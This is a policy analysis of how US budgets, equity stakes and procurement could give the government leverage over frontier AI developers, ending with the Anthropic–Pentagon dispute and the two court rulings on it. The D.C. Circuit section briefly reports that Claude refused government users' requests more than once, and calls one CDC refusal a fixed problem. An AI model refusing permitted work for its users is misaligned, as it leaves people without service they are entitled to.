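Members of the president's own party had doubts about reconciliation. In April, Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, told Air Force officials that he would put priority needs in the regular budget or in a supplemental request. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were also doubtful by June.

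A supplemental request, which asks for extra money during the year, was the obvious alternative. The White House sent Congress one for $87.6 billion on June 24, mainly to cover the war with Iran. About $67 billion was for defense. Lackey, who works for Onebrief, a company that sells AI planning software to the military, found no dedicated money for AI software in the request and argued that Congress should add some. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

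The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill in June in a 34–27 party-line vote and left the $350 billion to a separate reconciliation package, MeriTalk reported. The full House passed its authorization bill in July. In September, the Congressional Research Service compared the administration's request with these two bills and the Senate's authorization bill, and its table shows no money for the AI arsenal in any of the three bills.

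The House committee did address AI in smaller ways. It added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026). This could slow a federal building program, because bases are a natural place for government-owned computing. In their *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*, the committee's Democrats objected that the bill lets the defense secretary cut $1 billion on the assumption that AI tools will save money.

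The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections made reconciliation even less likely. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that the expected next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defense spending at $1 trillion. The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). He thought any bill would have to be much smaller and pay for military operations in Venezuela and Iran. On November 23, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026).

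Senate appropriators tried to rescue part of the reconciliation request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget in their November draft. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists the main items: $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and $3 billion for the drone group. If all of that money came from the reconciliation request, these items account for about $59 billion of the $69 billion. Even if all the rest went to AI infrastructure, the arsenal would get less than a quarter of the $46 billion.

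Total spending in the Senate draft is almost the same as in the regular request, so the appropriators had to cut other programs to make room for these items. Even Golden Dome, one of the president's best-known projects, lost almost half of the administration's request. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee said relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success. The final bill could be smaller, since Coons expected a total closer to $1 trillion.

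Congress never voted on the AI arsenal by itself, and the program depended on a bill that lost support for other reasons. Its failure to fund the arsenal is therefore weak evidence that members oppose spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. In 2025, when Republicans could pass a reconciliation bill, they gave defense more than three times the arsenal's cost. Congress could plausibly appropriate $46 billion if it made AI one of its top priorities, but in 2026 munitions, missile defense and fighters came first.

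### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power such a program could assemble by the end of 2027. They assumed ample money and political support, so their estimate is about physical limits and does not predict what Congress would do.

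Their first method starts with $244 billion a year for three years. They assume that 80% goes to hardware, or about $195 billion a year. Because chips improve, each dollar buys 30% more computing speed each year. The three years of purchases therefore buy as much computing speed as 3.99 years of spending at 2025 prices (1 + 1.3 + 1.69), or about $779 billion. At 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, that buys 1.7 × 10²² operations per second, equivalent to about 17 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

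They then suppose that the project uses all these chips for one training run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, but they run twice as fast as the figure above implies because they use less precise arithmetic:

*1.7 × 10²² operations per second × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.*

The second method uses Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho estimate that the United States already had $99 billion worth of AI hardware in mid-2025 and would add about $230 billion a year. Together, this is equivalent to 27 million H100s, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under the first method's assumptions about speed, the figure would be about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

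In the first method, the government buys new chips. The second counts nearly all the chips that American companies own or would buy anyway, because Berg and Ho define a national project as one that consolidates private computing power. Merging the companies' chips would require their consent or a legal order, and would leave them unable to work independently. Only the first method estimates how much computing power federal money could add, and it assumes that manufacturers could supply all those chips without raising prices.

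Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average electricity use of 5.7 gigawatts. They assume that newer chips use less energy for the same work and that cooling and other equipment add 10%. Developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The generators for the project might cost only about $8 billion. Large power plants have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho expect that the government could speed this up, partly by giving the project's orders priority over other customers'.

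The power estimate may be too low. Its listed assumptions include 40% utilization, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their rated arithmetic speed. A chip working at that speed can use much more than 40% of its maximum power. If Berg and Ho reduced the power requirement in proportion to utilization, the same cluster at full power would need 18.5 gigawatts. That would exceed the new gas capacity they cite, although the project could spread its chips across several sites.

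### How private spending has changed the estimate

Berg and Ho's July 2025 estimate of $244 billion a year was a little more than they expected companies to spend on AI hardware in the United States. Private spending has since grown well past that. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 65% of that went to servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, they spent about $137 billion on such hardware in three months, or 70% of what the Apollo-sized project would spend on hardware in a year. The comparison is rough because the companies' figures are worldwide and include ordinary cloud equipment, but a federal project would no longer be the largest buyer.

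This makes the first method's assumption about prices less realistic. A new buyer with $195 billion a year would bid against companies that already complain of late deliveries, probably raising prices. The government would then get fewer than 17 million H100 equivalents, and some of its budget would only raise American developers' costs and chipmakers' profits.

On the other hand, Berg and Ho's project is much larger than the government would need to match current models. They were asking how far training could grow, so they imagined using every chip for a single run, which companies have not done. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be at least 2,000 times larger than the runs that trained most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Berg and Ho warn that a project on this scale would first need many smaller experiments and test runs, which take time whatever the budget.

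### The cost of one public developer

A government that wanted its own frontier developer could copy one company rather than the whole industry. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's operating costs, excluding non-cash charges, are about $62 billion a year, of which $40 billion is for computing and $22 billion is for everything else. Much of this pays for serving customers. A public developer with only federal users would need far less computing for that and would not need a large sales staff.

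Suppose that research and training account for half of Anthropic's computing bill, or $20 billion a year. Suppose also that a public developer would need that amount plus half of what Anthropic spends on everything else, or $11 billion. The public developer would then cost $31 billion a year. Both shares are guesses, and a new organization would also have to spend money repeating mistakes that Anthropic has already made. Still, the $46 billion request would cover about 18 months, and the $152 billion that defense received in 2025 would cover almost five years.

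This seriously qualifies step 1. No plausible appropriation would match all private AI spending, but one large law could fund a public developer for several years. Any leverage this gave the government would depend on how private developers responded.

### A public developer as a bargaining tool

A public developer would strengthen the government's bargaining position, because agencies could use the public model if a company refused the government's terms. They would lose less if negotiations broke down, so they could hold out for better terms.

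Anthropic might not mind losing a federal agency's business to a public model or a rival company's, because its defense contract was a tiny share of its revenue. A public developer would also make the government less dependent on private developers, but it would not give the government control over what they train and release.

It could get some control indirectly, by making threats more believable. In the earlier example of a threatened ban on contractors' use of a developer's products, the ban would cost the developer $3 billion a year and the 60-day review $450 million. The developer therefore agrees to the review only if it thinks that refusing would create more than a 15% chance of the ban taking effect:

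*$450 million ÷ $3 billion = 15%.*

At first, the developer puts the chance at 10% and refuses, partly because a ban would also hurt the military by taking a good model away from its suppliers. If contractors could switch to a public model, the ban would do less damage and officials would be more willing to impose it. The developer might then raise its estimate to 20% and accept the review. Federal money would have changed the company's decision without going to the company. But this works only if the government also has the legal power to exclude suppliers, and the public model would not help the order survive in court.

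The public model would not have to be the best in the world. If a task needs only a reliable model on secure computers, one that is a year old may be good enough. But for tasks such as finding flaws in an adversary's software, a year's delay could make the model nearly useless. The government would therefore have the most leverage over the companies on tasks that don't require their newest models.

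An agency in a dispute with one AI company can usually buy from a rival, which is cheaper than spending $31 billion a year on a public developer. A public developer would be most useful if all the leading companies refused the same condition, or if officials wanted to restrict all of them at once.

### Chips, staff and time

Chips are the most immediate obstacle, because cloud companies order equipment years ahead. A federal buyer could wait its turn, pay more, or use legal powers to move ahead of other customers. If it used those powers, the government would be relying on legal force as well as money, and it would be taking chips from the companies it wanted to influence. That might increase the government's leverage in the short term, but it would slow American AI development, which the administration wants to speed up.

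Computing power without researchers would produce little. The government could set up a laboratory under a private contractor, as it has for nuclear weapons design, and pay more than civil service salaries, but it could not easily offer shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Staff who already own such shares would need another reason to leave, such as concern about safety or a sense of public duty. The project could need fewer researchers because AI models now do much of the coding. But private developers own the best models, so the project might depend on the companies it was supposed to replace.

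Owning computers without developing a model would give the government a weaker version of the same outside option, and is closer to what the $46 billion would have bought. A company could install its model on federal machines under a license, which would make it harder for the company to cut off access suddenly. The government could keep using the installed version during a dispute if the license allowed it. But the company would still decide whether to supply the next version, and with new models arriving every few months, the government's copy would soon fall behind.

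The project would also take a long time. The administration requested the arsenal in April 2026, and more than seven months later Congress had not funded it. If the money arrived in 2027 and was committed as slowly as the 2025 reconciliation funds, half of it would still be uncommitted in 2028. Construction can be very fast. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, though Berg and Ho say 16 months would normally be impressive for a similar project. But researchers would then have to run experiments, fix failures and train several generations of models while their private competitors kept improving.

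The public developer would need new money from Congress throughout that time. A private developer deciding whether to accept a federal condition would consider how long the public project was likely to last. If it expected the next Congress to cut the budget, it could refuse and wait. The Senate committee's complaint about munitions applies here too, since it believed that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would produce none of the progress it wanted.

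## Whether buying shares would give the government control

The government could buy part of an existing AI developer instead of building its own. By June 2026 the Trump administration had invested directly in at least ten companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Shares are one of the financial instruments missing from step 3 of the erosion argument. But shares bring control only if they carry the necessary powers, and the leading AI companies have withheld those powers from their investors.

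### What shareholders can decide

Shareholders in a US company elect its directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the company's charter, but they do not run the business. The directors appoint the chief executive and supervise the business. An owner with most of the votes can control the company indirectly, by replacing directors until the board appoints managers who will do what the owner wants. An owner with a tenth of the votes usually needs other shareholders' support to do this.

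Investors who want more control can negotiate for a board seat or a veto. A board seat brings early information and one vote among several, but directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, regardless of who chose them. A veto lets an investor block a particular kind of decision, such as the sale of a factory. Governments sometimes hold vetoes through a golden share, a single share that lets its holder block specified decisions even though it may have almost no financial value.

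A veto only lets officials block changes. With the right veto, they could keep a new model off the market or stop a company from withdrawing a model that the military uses, but they could not make the company train a model it did not want to train.

### Who holds the votes at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls the company through shares that carry ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public carry one. In 2025, he had about 61% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, so he could have outvoted the government even if it had bought all the other shares. Alphabet's two founders hold a little over half of its votes in a similar way.

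A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the business and Microsoft held about 27%. Only the foundation appoints the directors, and it can replace them at any time, so Microsoft could not choose the board despite its larger stake.

The restructuring also shows how a government can gain some influence over releases without buying shares. Delaware's attorney general, who oversees charities incorporated in the state, agreed not to oppose the plan after securing several commitments, including that the foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model. State officials do not sit on the committee, so the commitment falls short of government control.

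Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the board's seven directors through a special share, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders' single share carries 50.1% of that vote, and all the ordinary Class A shares together carry 49.9%.

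A government that bought every Class A share in Anthropic could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. The company warned investors that Class A holders' votes will usually not change the result (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The founders' voting power has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes follow the split among Class A holders. They lose this power if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a large shareholder could then win board seats, but only slowly, because directors would start serving staggered three-year terms. The trust would still elect a majority of the board.

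Seats on the trust would therefore be more useful to officials than shares. Any three of the five trustees can decide who fills four of the seven board seats. But the government cannot buy a seat on the trust, because the existing trustees choose new ones. Even the trustees' decisions may not be final. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

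Some of Anthropic's investors have other rights by contract. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers to finance its payments and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, though this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. The government could likewise include a release review in a share purchase agreement. Whether Anthropic accepted would depend on its alternatives, as it would with a loan.

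### What 5%, 10% and 51% would cost

Published valuations of Anthropic differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. On December 3, 2026, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a Chinese business news item, valued the company at $1.57 trillion, with shares at $118.86. On the same day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion, with shares at $122.14. The small difference in share price explains little of the gap, since the two valuations imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares respectively.

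The lower count seems to cover only shares that already exist. Reuters used that method before the listing to get a valuation of $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). The higher count probably adds shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The table uses the lower valuation, $1.57 trillion. Each Anthropic stake would cost about 40% more on the higher one.

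The table uses a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. That figure is less certain, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still described it in December as a target for private fundraising. At the March valuation of $852 billion, the OpenAI stakes would cost about a third less.

| Stake | Cost | Compared with enacted non-defense AI research ($3.3 billion) | Compared with the requested AI arsenal ($46 billion) | Compared with one year of an Apollo-sized program ($244 billion) |
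|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $63 billion | 19 times | 1.4 times | 26% |
| 5% of Anthropic | $79 billion | 24 times | 1.7 times | 32% |
| 10% of OpenAI | $125 billion | 38 times | 2.7 times | 51% |
| 10% of Anthropic | $157 billion | 48 times | 3.4 times | 64% |
| 51% of OpenAI | $638 billion | 193 times | 14 times | 2.6 times |
| 51% of Anthropic | $801 billion | 243 times | 17 times | 3.3 times |

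A tenth of Anthropic would cost slightly more than the $152 billion that Congress gave defense through reconciliation in 2025. Majority stakes in both companies would cost about $1.44 trillion, almost as much as the administration's whole defense request for fiscal 2027. The actual price would be higher, because buying that many shares would push up the share price and many holders would wait for a better offer. The government might recover some of this by selling the shares later, but Congress would have to provide the money first.

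These sums assume that the government buys existing shares. That money would go to the sellers, so the developer would gain nothing from the purchase and would have no reason to accept conditions. Buying newly issued shares would put the money into the company, but it would also increase the number of shares, so the same percentage would cost more:

*cost = current value × stake ÷ (1 − stake).*

A 10% stake in Anthropic would cost $174 billion, and 51% would cost $1.63 trillion. The company has little need for the money. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand even before its listing.

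A majority stake would therefore be very expensive and, under the current charters, would not give the government control. A determined Congress could fund smaller stakes, but they would carry few or no votes that mattered. Two deals from 2025 show what a government can get when it negotiates for special terms.

### Intel

In August 2025, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a total of $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10%. It did not need a new appropriation. Of the total, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from an award for making secure chips for the military.

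The government took no board seat at Intel and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to claw back $2.2 billion of earlier grants or share in profits from them. It may even have lost influence, because before the deal it could have withheld grant payments if Intel missed its construction targets.

One term did aim at a specific decision. The government received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for about 240 million more shares at $20. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. Officials cannot forbid a sale, but they can make one expensive for Intel's other shareholders. At $80 a share, the cost to them would be roughly

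*240 million shares × ($80 − $20) = $14.4 billion.*

A similar warrant could penalize an AI developer for releasing a model without a government review. It would help officials enforce an agreement the developer had already made, but they would still have to offer something in return for that agreement. The government owes OpenAI and Anthropic no grants on the scale of Intel's. The full $8.9 billion it invested in Intel would buy about 0.7% of OpenAI or 0.6% of Anthropic.

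In May 2026, the administration again exchanged grants for shares, this time with nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM. The grants totaled $2.013 billion, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries reportedly planned to give the government about 1% of its shares, according to Deutscher (2026), *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. The method suits companies that want a subsidy and are small enough for it to matter.

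### U.S. Steel

The government obtained much stronger rights over U.S. Steel without paying for them. Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it in June after the companies signed a security agreement and gave the government a golden share.

The share lets the president veto a move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, a change of the company's name, cuts to promised investment, the transfer of production or jobs abroad, and some plant closures. The government can also appoint one independent director.

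Officials used this power within months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company's chief executive that the president would use the golden share to prevent it. U.S. Steel dropped the plan. This comes close to control in the sense used here, since officials changed an important operating decision against the managers' wishes.

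The government had this bargaining power because Nippon legally needed its approval to complete the purchase. Under the bargaining test, refusing the golden share meant losing the whole deal. The government got several vetoes at U.S. Steel in exchange for a legal approval, while the billions of dollars it paid at Intel got it a financial penalty on one decision. The comparison supports step 6 of the erosion argument, that leverage must come from legal and regulatory powers, although two deals in other industries are a small sample.

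Frontier developers rarely need the government's permission for a takeover, but they sometimes need other decisions from it. At the start of July 2026, the Commerce Department removed export controls it had imposed on one of Anthropic's models, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Officials could ask for a golden share in return for such a decision. The company would then have to decide whether the golden share's vetoes were worse than the controls.

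### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

OpenAI suggested a government stake to the White House more than a year before the idea became public in June 2026. In April, it published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI. The fund could pay its returns to American households, much as Alaska distributes oil money to its residents. OpenAI would give shares to the government to spread the gains from AI.

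President Trump confirmed in June that his administration was considering something similar, a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". In the plans then being discussed, companies would give up shares voluntarily, and the government might use the returns to pay dividends to households. Officials had not decided how large the stakes would be. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump was still pursuing the idea later that month.

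On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested a 5% government stake in talks with the administration. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes the idea as a 5% contribution from each leading developer. The OpenAI stake was worth $42.6 billion at the time and would be worth about $63 billion if the company were valued at $1.25 trillion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress.

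*Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic took no part in the idea at first. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October, none of its five share classes was for the government. It had instead put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company by its count, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $100 billion at the December 3 share price.

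In June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced plans for a bill that would require a much larger transfer, with leading AI companies handing over 50% of their shares. He would spend the money from the shares on health care, education, housing and other public goods. Trump said of his and Sanders's economic views that "we have certain things that aren't that far apart", but Trump's plan relied on voluntary gifts.

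The government would not have to pay the prices in the table for shares it received through gifts or compulsory transfers, so the size of federal budgets would no longer be an obstacle. But it would still need enough votes to control the company. The reported terms of the 5% idea cover who would receive the returns but include little about how anyone would vote the shares. At OpenAI, the foundation would still choose the directors. A law that transferred half of a company to the government could also rewrite the company's voting rules, but the government's control would then come from the law. Congress could also require a release review by law without taking any shares.

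It was also unclear who would manage the money. PYMNTS notes that Congress would have to appropriate any earnings that went to the Treasury, while a separate fund could lead to a political fight over who controlled it.

### Influence and conflicts of interest

Supporters of public stakes can argue that votes matter less when the shareholder is the government. Managers know that the same government writes regulations, awards contracts and grants licenses, so they may listen to it more than to an ordinary investor with a 10% stake. Intel made a similar point in August 2025, when it warned investors that the government's stake, together with its powers over laws and regulations, might limit Intel's ability to make deals that would benefit shareholders.

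It is hard to tell how much of this influence comes from owning shares. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan went to the White House within days, before the government owned any shares. In that case, the stake looks more like a result of the government's influence than a cause of it.

The main objection is that a stake gives the government a reason to protect the company. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If so, a company that gave the government a 5% stake would gain some leverage over the government.

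The strength of the motive might depend on the size of the government's stake. Five percent of both companies is worth about $141 billion, or about $1,100 for each of roughly 130 million American households. If a fund paid out 4% a year, each household would receive about $43. A regulation that cut both companies' value by a fifth would reduce that payment by about $9 a year, which few voters would notice. With Sanders's 50%, the payment would be about $430 and the reduction about $87. Voters might well object to that, especially if the money arrived as a check.

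Officials may care about the share price even when voters do not. Intel's shares had roughly quadrupled by June 2026, and the White House called the deal a "direct windfall for American taxpayers". An administration that takes credit for a rising share price will find it harder to do anything that would lower it.

If the government owned shares in only some developers, it would have a reason to favor them over their rivals when awarding contracts. Taking a 5% stake in every leading developer would reduce that problem, but it would give officials a reason to protect the whole group from new competitors.

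The public would suffer from an AI disaster whether or not the government owned shares. Even if that makes the government care more about safety than private investors do, buying shares would not add to its concern. It would only give the government a share of the profits, so strict regulation would cost it more money. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the shares to an independent fund that had no contact with regulators, but that would also remove most of the informal influence that is supposed to make up for the lack of votes.

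## The government as customer and the Anthropic dispute

A government that owns no shares in an AI developer can still be its customer. It can make a contract conditional on certain terms and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses them. Its leverage depends on how much of the developer's income it provides and how easily the developer could replace that income.

### Large and small customers

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, made 73% of its $71 billion of sales in 2024 to the US government, according to its annual report. Most of the rest went to foreign buyers, who usually need the US government's permission to buy American weapons. F-35 fighters have no private market, so Lockheed has to build what the Pentagon wants. The Pentagon can't easily drop Lockheed, because few other companies make modern fighters, but Lockheed would lose most of its business if it did.

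Frontier developers sell mainly to businesses and the public. The defense contract that Anthropic won in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years. At $100 million a year, that would be 0.7% of the $14 billion in annual revenue reported in February 2026, and about 0.15% of the $68 billion annual rate reached by the third quarter. OpenAI won a defense contract with the same ceiling, and the full $200 million equals 1.5% of its 2025 revenue. Both companies also sell to civilian agencies and government contractors, so they depend on federal money somewhat more than these shares suggest.

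Suppose the government wanted to matter as much to Anthropic as it does to Lockheed. If all of Anthropic's existing customers were private and stayed, federal purchases would have to reach

*$68 billion × 0.73 ÷ 0.27 ≈ $184 billion a year,*

which is four times the entire AI arsenal request. Ordinary purchasing therefore fits the erosion argument well. No plausible budget would make the government a customer that Anthropic could not afford to lose.

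Some AI developers belong to companies that also sell the government other services. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, launches satellites for the military and astronauts for NASA, and Google sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Officials could threaten those sales in a dispute about AI. Anthropic has no second business like these, so its dispute with the Pentagon is a fairly good test of what the government can do to a developer that barely needs its money.

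### The contract and the two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) used a version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security review that cleared it for top secret work.

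The terms of use for Claude Gov allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without human approval. The Pentagon awarded the July 2025 contract with those limits in place.

That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to a supplier without these limits if it needed one.

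So the Pentagon had won most of what it asked for before it made any recorded threat. Its value as a customer may have helped, but Anthropic also wanted to support national security work, so that early success is weak evidence that the money mattered.

Positions hardened in January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so exempting Anthropic would have meant departing from a general policy. A disagreement also arose over the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court media reports that said it had raised concerns about the raid with Palantir, a data analysis company.

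Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could reasonably object to that. But Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use its executive questioned, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

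### The ultimatum and the designations

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. He would have been treating Claude as a danger to the military in the first case and as essential in the second. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

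The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3, he signed formal designations under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

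Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also ended or blocked the use of Claude within days. The measures have since had different outcomes in court.

| Measure | What it covered | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Use of Anthropic's technology by all federal agencies | San Francisco court blocked agencies from carrying it out in March and ruled against them in August |
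| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | San Francisco court blocked it in March and found it unlawful in August |
| Designation under a 2010 law | National security systems | San Francisco court blocked it in March and set it aside in August |
| Designation under a 2018 law | Pentagon purchases and contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force since March; appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

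Hegseth's announcement was potentially the most damaging of the four. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military, supply Anthropic with computing power and sell its models through their marketplaces. Taken literally, the announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Carrying it out could have crippled Anthropic, but the Pentagon could also have lost some of its main suppliers.

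The government later conceded that no law gave Hegseth this power. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could still have enforced the ban informally, by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so the company had to bring its other claims elsewhere. Lin temporarily blocked the three measures before her on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

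The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, and held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. She found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once the Pentagon had installed a version, the company could not change it, shut it down or see how the military used it. The Pentagon also tested each new version before approving it.

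Lin found several faults in the procedure. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the government's records showed that he had. Pentagon rules required the department's intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He finished his four-page memo on March 2, after Hegseth had publicly announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

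She also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by normal means and buy from another company.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed a brief in Washington supporting the government. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a defense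 contractor could not use it for unrelated commercial work.

### The ruling in Washington

The 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its use. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

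The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without having a bad motive. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the product to deny its use, even if its reasons are good. The judges also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once.

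At least one of those refusals is weaker evidence than it sounds. It involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem and that nobody at the agency seemed to suspect bad intent.

The two courts also considered different stages of a model's life. Lin emphasized that Anthropic cannot access or alter a version the Pentagon has already installed. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Both points are correct, but the second matters more for leverage because an installed version soon falls behind newer ones.

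But the Pentagon would have the same problem with every developer. Lin recorded the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic was different because it had openly said there were uses it would not permit. Another developer could train the same refusals into its model without announcing them, and this designation would not stop it.

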